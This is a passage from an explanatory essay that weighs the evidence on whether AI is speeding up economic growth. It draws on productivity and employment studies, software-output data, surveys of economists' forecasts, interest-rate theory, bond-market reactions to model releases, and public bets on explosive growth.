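If AI were speeding up productivity growth, the effect should be largest in the industries that can use AI most. Soto and colleagues compare three groups of industries, ranging from those with high exposure to AI (information, finance and professional services) to those with low exposure (construction, transport and hospitality). Productivity seems to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the gap has not clearly widened. The comparison could miss some gains. In many services, statisticians estimate output from revenue, so if AI makes legal advice cheaper, a law firm may appear to produce less. Gains may also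 be counted in a different industry, such as construction if an accountant's use of AI helps a builder's business.

The most likely reason for such a small effect is that people still use AI for little of their work. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of workers used generative AI in August 2025. Narayanan cites an earlier figure, that 40% of adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saves a quarter of that time, productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%, the range he gives. Korinek and colleagues' figure for mid-2026 is 1.4% of all work, which is within Narayanan's range for working hours.

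Business surveys also show that AI use is wide but shallow. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. Soto and colleagues report that the share answering yes is rising and that larger firms are generally more likely to use AI, while other surveys find that most firms don't use it intensively.

Revenue shows how much customers will pay for AI, and it is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, equivalent to about 0.3% of American GDP, though some of their customers are abroad. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by July 2029, more than 8% of today's American GDP. The industry's current size therefore matters much less than how long it can keep growing. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's benefits, because customers may get far more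 value than they pay for, or may be paying for experiments they will later abandon.

### Jobs for young workers

The most discussed sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in jobs more exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, and jobs less exposed, such as care work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall.

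The three economists controlled for anything that affected all of a firm's workers equally, so a company doing badly overall can't explain the result, but a shock to particular occupations could. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The fall also began when AI models were much weaker than they are now.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable change in the earnings or hours of workers who used chatbots. In 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the study could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than about 1%.

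Both studies could be right. Denmark's records show what happened to people who already had jobs, while the American fall may come from firms hiring fewer people. Soto and colleagues cite other early research finding that AI has reduced hiring of young workers more than it has caused layoffs. The American data also extend several months later. Still, Denmark's results are strong evidence against any large, general effect of chatbots on employment before 2025. Neither study covers the much more capable agents of 2026.

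Even if AI caused the whole 13% fall, the effect on total employment would be small, because few workers are both young and in the most exposed jobs. If they made up 2% of all workers, the fall would amount to about a quarter of 1% of employment. Total hours worked in American business were 0.2% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A fall would be expected if machines were replacing people, but the share had been declining since long before generative AI.

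### Twice the code, a third more software

Software development is the best place to look for a larger effect, since AI is good at it and programmers adopted AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that ordered them to double their output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) in early 2025, before the order, and 44.3 in April 2026. New staff don't explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active both before and after increased their output by slightly more. The share of changes the company later had to undo did not go up.

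Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, an AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856. Pull requests rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the tool's cost per pull request rose from under $2 to about $19. The tool is still cheap compared with a developer's time. If a developer costs the company $150,000 a year, the tool pays for itself by making the developer about 7% more productive.

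It is less clear that productivity doubled. The company told its developers to raise the number that the study measures, and the study had no comparison group without that order. Developers can raise the number partly by splitting the same work into smaller changes. Few of the changes were undone, which suggests that the code worked, but not that anybody needed it.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Leon Yang studied AI's effect on both coding and releases of finished software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

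A calculation shows how both numbers could be right. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other steps in making a release, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding had taken about 36% of the time. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56%.

This is the clearest evidence in current data of weak links, though the pattern may not last. Developers have started using AI to review and test code, which would remove part of the delay. The weak growth in downloads is a different problem, because people may have little use for more apps. These figures also exclude any benefit from programs that companies write only for their own use.

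### What would separate the forecasts?

People who expect explosive growth don't expect it yet, because AI can't do most work. For now, they predict fast growth in investment and revenue but little change in total output. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same near-term prediction, because most firms have barely begun to adapt. When supporters of *AI 2027* asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". Jones's theory of weak links also predicts large gains in coding but small ones in GDP.

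AI's current effects are too small to distinguish between these views using GDP data. If AI does 1.4% of all work and makes that work 35% more productive, output is about 0.5% higher than it would otherwise be. Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared, that adds little more than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. By comparison, a revision in November changed the GDP growth estimate for a single quarter by 0.9 points.

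GDP may not settle the question for some time. Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 all start from 1.4%. The table shows the results by the end of 2027, assuming that the share of work done with AI grows at a constant percentage rate towards each scenario's figure and that the 35% gain stays the same.

| Scenario | Growth in 2030 | Share of work done with AI, end of 2027 | Gain in output, end of 2027 |
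|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |

GDP would then differ by only about one point between the most and least dramatic scenarios after 18 months. Strong consumer spending or a bad winter could hide that difference. But AI would be doing more than twice as much work in the most dramatic scenario as in the least, which a survey of working hours could detect. The Census Bureau's main measure can't, because it counts a firm that used AI once in the past two weeks the same as one that depends on it.

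Soto and colleagues suggest watching for faster productivity growth in industries exposed to AI than in others, productivity gains following AI investment, and lasting changes in employment among exposed workers. The first would be the most informative, provided that it lasted more than a few quarters and happened across several industries, since software alone could boom under any of the three views.

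## What do economists and financial markets expect?

GDP data can't yet show how much AI will raise growth. In published estimates and surveys, most economists expect a far smaller increase than Hassabis or Aschenbrenner do. Investors who expect a boom should already be changing how they save and borrow, but it is harder to work out what investors expect.

### From 0.07 to 30 points a year

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, mostly over about ten years. The table shows nine of them.

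| Estimate | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 |
| International Monetary Fund, for Europe, 2025 | 0.2 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 |

Twelve of the 14 estimates are below 3 percentage points and the other two are 18 and 30, so none falls within the 10 to 15% growth that Dario Amodei gave in The New York Times. The two highest figures are not really forecasts for the next ten years. Korinek and Suh's 18% is the total growth rate in a scenario where machines can do everything. Ege Erdil, who led the GATE paper, said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, although the model produces that figure with some reasonable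 settings.

Some comparisons also mix up annual rates and ten-year totals. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures, but this compares 0.71% over ten years with 18% every year. Per year, the difference is about 250-fold.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, reaches the lowest figure by multiplying a few numbers. Cunningham lists the main ones:

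1. AI can affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Automating a task cuts its labour cost by 27%.

Multiplying the three gives 1.2%. But labour is only part of what a task costs, and Acemoglu's result of 0.71% implies that labour makes up about 57% of the cost. Spread over ten years, 0.71% is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even the 0.71% may be too high, because the evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the ten-year total to 0.53%.

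The method relies on Hulten's theorem. If a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but read the research differently and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much. The Penn Wharton Budget Model kept the 23% but assumed that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP and that cost savings would grow over time. It projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

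Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023 and 2024. The 20% share comes from judgements about what GPT-4 could help with. In METR's tests, GPT-4 could manage software tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks that take a week, so the share must be higher now, at least for work on a computer. The 27% saving in labour costs looks less dated. It is equivalent to making workers 37% more productive, which is close to the 35% in Anthropic's modest scenario for 2030.

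An assumption that firms will hand 4.6% of work to AI by 2034 is probably too low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, so the share would have to grow by about 16% a year to reach 4.6%. Even in Anthropic's modest scenario, the share grows about twice as fast.

But raising the inputs to Acemoglu's method isn't enough to produce a forecast of explosive growth. Doubling all three inputs would multiply the result by eight, to 5.7% over ten years, or less than 0.6 points a year. Even if AI did every task and labour cost nothing, costs would fall by 57%. The same resources would then produce 2.3 times as much, or growth of about 9% a year for a decade. Explosive growth requires things the method leaves out, mainly the extra machines people would build and the new ideas AI might find.

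Acemoglu and Korinek also disagree about which tasks AI will be able to learn. As AI Frontiers explains, Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where success depends on context and may not be obvious for a long time. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI keeps moving up. Recent progress supports Korinek's view of how far AI can advance, but it has been fastest where success is easy to check, which fits Acemoglu's distinction.

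Acemoglu wrote in a Kent Clark Center poll of economists that substantial growth would require applications that raise productivity, and added, "These aren't around yet." Coding agents now come much closer to being such applications, but so far they have increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

### What five groups forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* measures economists' expectations more directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

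Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

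AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

The table shows median forecasts of annual US growth, averaged over the five years before each date. The "AI experts" group combines company staff and policy researchers.

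| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Growth of 2.5% is higher than most official forecasts, which are around 2% for the next few years. At 3.5%, an economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%, but that is still below the 4.1% the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a 10% chance of growth exceeding 7%, and the median AI expert saw a 10% chance of it exceeding 9.3%.

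In their written answers, economists most often explained the low figures by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

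This result is strong evidence about the economists who answered, but it doesn't refute Cunningham. His compilation includes models that assume AI will do nearly all work, and few people in the survey expected anything like that. If two economists both think rapid progress would add only one percentage point to growth, their overall growth forecasts can't differ much because one gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and the other gives it 20%.

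The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses disagreement about which is more likely. And two people who chose the same scenario may have imagined AI with different capabilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited, because the written answers described fairly similar capabilities.

### Did they take the rapid scenario at face value?

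Growth of 3.5% seems very low for a world where machines have outperformed people at most physical and cognitive work for twenty years. Other answers suggest that the economists were imagining something less dramatic. In the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They expected unemployment to be 6% in both years.

These answers are consistent with each other if AI is a good assistant. Suppose growth would be 2% a year if AI spread no further. Raising the share of work hours assisted by AI from 24% to 62% over twenty years would increase growth to 3.5% a year if AI slightly more than doubled what a worker got done in each assisted hour. But an AI that was better than people at most tasks, at no greater cost, could do much of that work on its own.

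Respondents had some reason to be cautious, because Karger and colleagues told them that the scenarios described what AI could do and that laws, habits or technical problems might delay its use. Low use in 2030 is therefore consistent with the scenario. Such delays are a weaker explanation for low use in 2050, though an economist who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did could still defend it.

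The survey's design may also have lowered the forecasts. The screen showed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. In their written answers, those who departed from the scenario usually assumed slower progress in robotics, which removes much of what makes the scenario rapid.

The survey shows convincingly that economists don't expect an industrial revolution within a decade. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if machines could do most work cheaply, because many respondents seem not to have accepted that premise. Respondents also answered before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, although more optimism about AI might not change their answers much. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario higher odds, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

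### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If many people expect this, would-be borrowers outnumber lenders, and interest rates rise until the two balance. The simplest version of the theory is

*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. Impatience, *ρ*, is how much people prefer having something now to having it later. The last term, *θ*, measures how much they dislike being much poorer at one time than at another.

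| Expected growth | Real interest rate if *θ* is 1 | Real interest rate if *θ* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

*Impatience is 1% a year throughout.*

Rates can rise even if investors aren't certain of a boom. Suppose *θ* is 1 and investors see a 20% chance that growth will be 10% a year for the next decade, and an 80% chance that it will be 2%. The ten-year real rate would rise from 3% to about 4.1%. That is less than it would rise if investors were certain of the average growth forecast, because people value savings most if the boom doesn't happen.

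In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this theory to test whether investors expected transformative AI. They argued that fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. But real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood.

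*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by Chow and colleagues, tests whether expected growth raises interest rates. Earlier researchers often had to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, which made real rates hard to measure. This paper instead uses bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and professional forecasts for 89 countries. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

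This is reasonable evidence for the theory under ordinary conditions. But none of those four economies grew at close to 10% a year over such a period. The data points also overlap, so the charts contain fewer independent cases than they appear to.

### What happened when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that yields on US government bonds, the interest rates investors earn on them, fell when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It covered 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and were still lower six weeks later. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen.

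To tell good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the AGI forecast on Metaculus moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 release dates and later around 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier.

The result doesn't depend on any single release and holds after controlling for other economic news, but it is weaker over longer periods. When Andrews and Farboodi compared all 30 dates with randomly chosen ones and corrected for testing many bonds, the fall was significant within 15 trading days of a release (*p* = 0.04) but not within 30 days (*p* = 0.13).

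Taken literally, the simple theory implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Or it implies that each release made investors think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi find the size of these effects surprising and doubt the simple model is right.

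By contrast, the overall level of interest rates has risen. The asset manager PIMCO tracks the real rate that markets imply for a five-year period starting five years ahead, and calculates that it has risen by about one percentage point since January 2023. That is close to the rise in the example with a 20% chance of a boom, but AI news doesn't seem to have caused it. The rate fell by a total of about one point on 43 days when major models came out, so it rose by a total of about two points on all the other days.

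A one-point rise in interest rates is also far short of the eight points that a confident forecast of 10% growth would require. Either investors don't expect a boom or something else is holding rates down.

### Could rates stay low before a boom?

One possibility is that most savers don't expect to share in the gains. If AI makes the owners of technology companies rich while threatening everyone else's wages, workers have a reason to save more and may prefer safe government bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In the model, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

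A model that treats the competition for wealth differently can give the opposite result. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that people expect their wealth when AI arrives to determine how much AI labour they will control. One-year interest rates then rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. So low rates can't rule out a boom unless we also know who investors think will benefit from it.

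Some evidence supports the idea that the gains will be concentrated. Economists in the Karger survey expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of American wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones, which anybody can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

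Andrews and Farboodi discuss two more explanations. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so a boom that enriched them could increase the supply of savings and push rates down. Good news about AI might also make government debt safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax. The cost of insuring against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against the second explanation.

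Markets could be wrong, in which case anyone who is sure that AGI is coming soon could make a lot of money by betting against long-term bonds. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rose from 3% to 11%, the bond would lose almost 90% of its value. Few investors seem to be making this bet, which is evidence that a boom is not widely expected. But investors read the same economists and look at the same past growth. If they share the survey's forecast of 2.5% growth, low interest rates don't provide independent support for it.

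### What AI share prices can tell us

Share prices, including those of AI companies, are an even less reliable guide to expected growth than bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the dates of the 30 model releases.

The releases may still have changed investors' growth forecasts. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate investors use to value those profits.

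Ignoring risk, if a company's dividends grow as fast as the economy, its shares are worth the next dividend divided by (*r* − *g*). With impatience at 1% and *θ* at 1, that is 100 times the dividend at any growth rate. If *θ* is 2, the shares are worth 33 times the dividend when growth is 2%, but only 9 times when it is 10%. A boom could therefore cut share prices by almost three quarters. Competition could also pass most of the benefits of AI to customers, leaving its developers with small profits.

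A long fall in AI share prices would matter more for how quickly companies can build, because they need investors' money for chips and power stations. If share prices stayed low and lenders became cautious, construction would slow regardless of what AI could do.

### A bet at four to one

Benjamin Moll, who with Alex Imas considers growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, has bet money on a related forecast. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms he and four others agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

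The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho. Both bets break even if the chance of such growth is 20%. If Moll thought the chance was only 2%, he could expect to gain about $9,000.

But the fast-growth side may need a probability higher than 20% to accept the bet because, as with interest rates, extra money is worth less to people who are already rich. If they expected to be twice as rich after a boom and to value each extra dollar half as much, they would need a probability of at least one in three. This matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

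AI could change the economy enormously without growth reaching the 15% threshold. At 10% growth, the economy would more than double in eight years, and Moll would still win the bet. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, with 15.4% growth in 2030, would fall just short if the population grew by 0.5%, because GDP per person would rise by 14.8%.

The deadline matters as much as the threshold. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that runs until January 2043. Barnett wins if world output or energy use in any single year is more than 30% above its previous annual peak. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 and explosive growth ten years later would side with Moll in his bet and with Barnett in this one.
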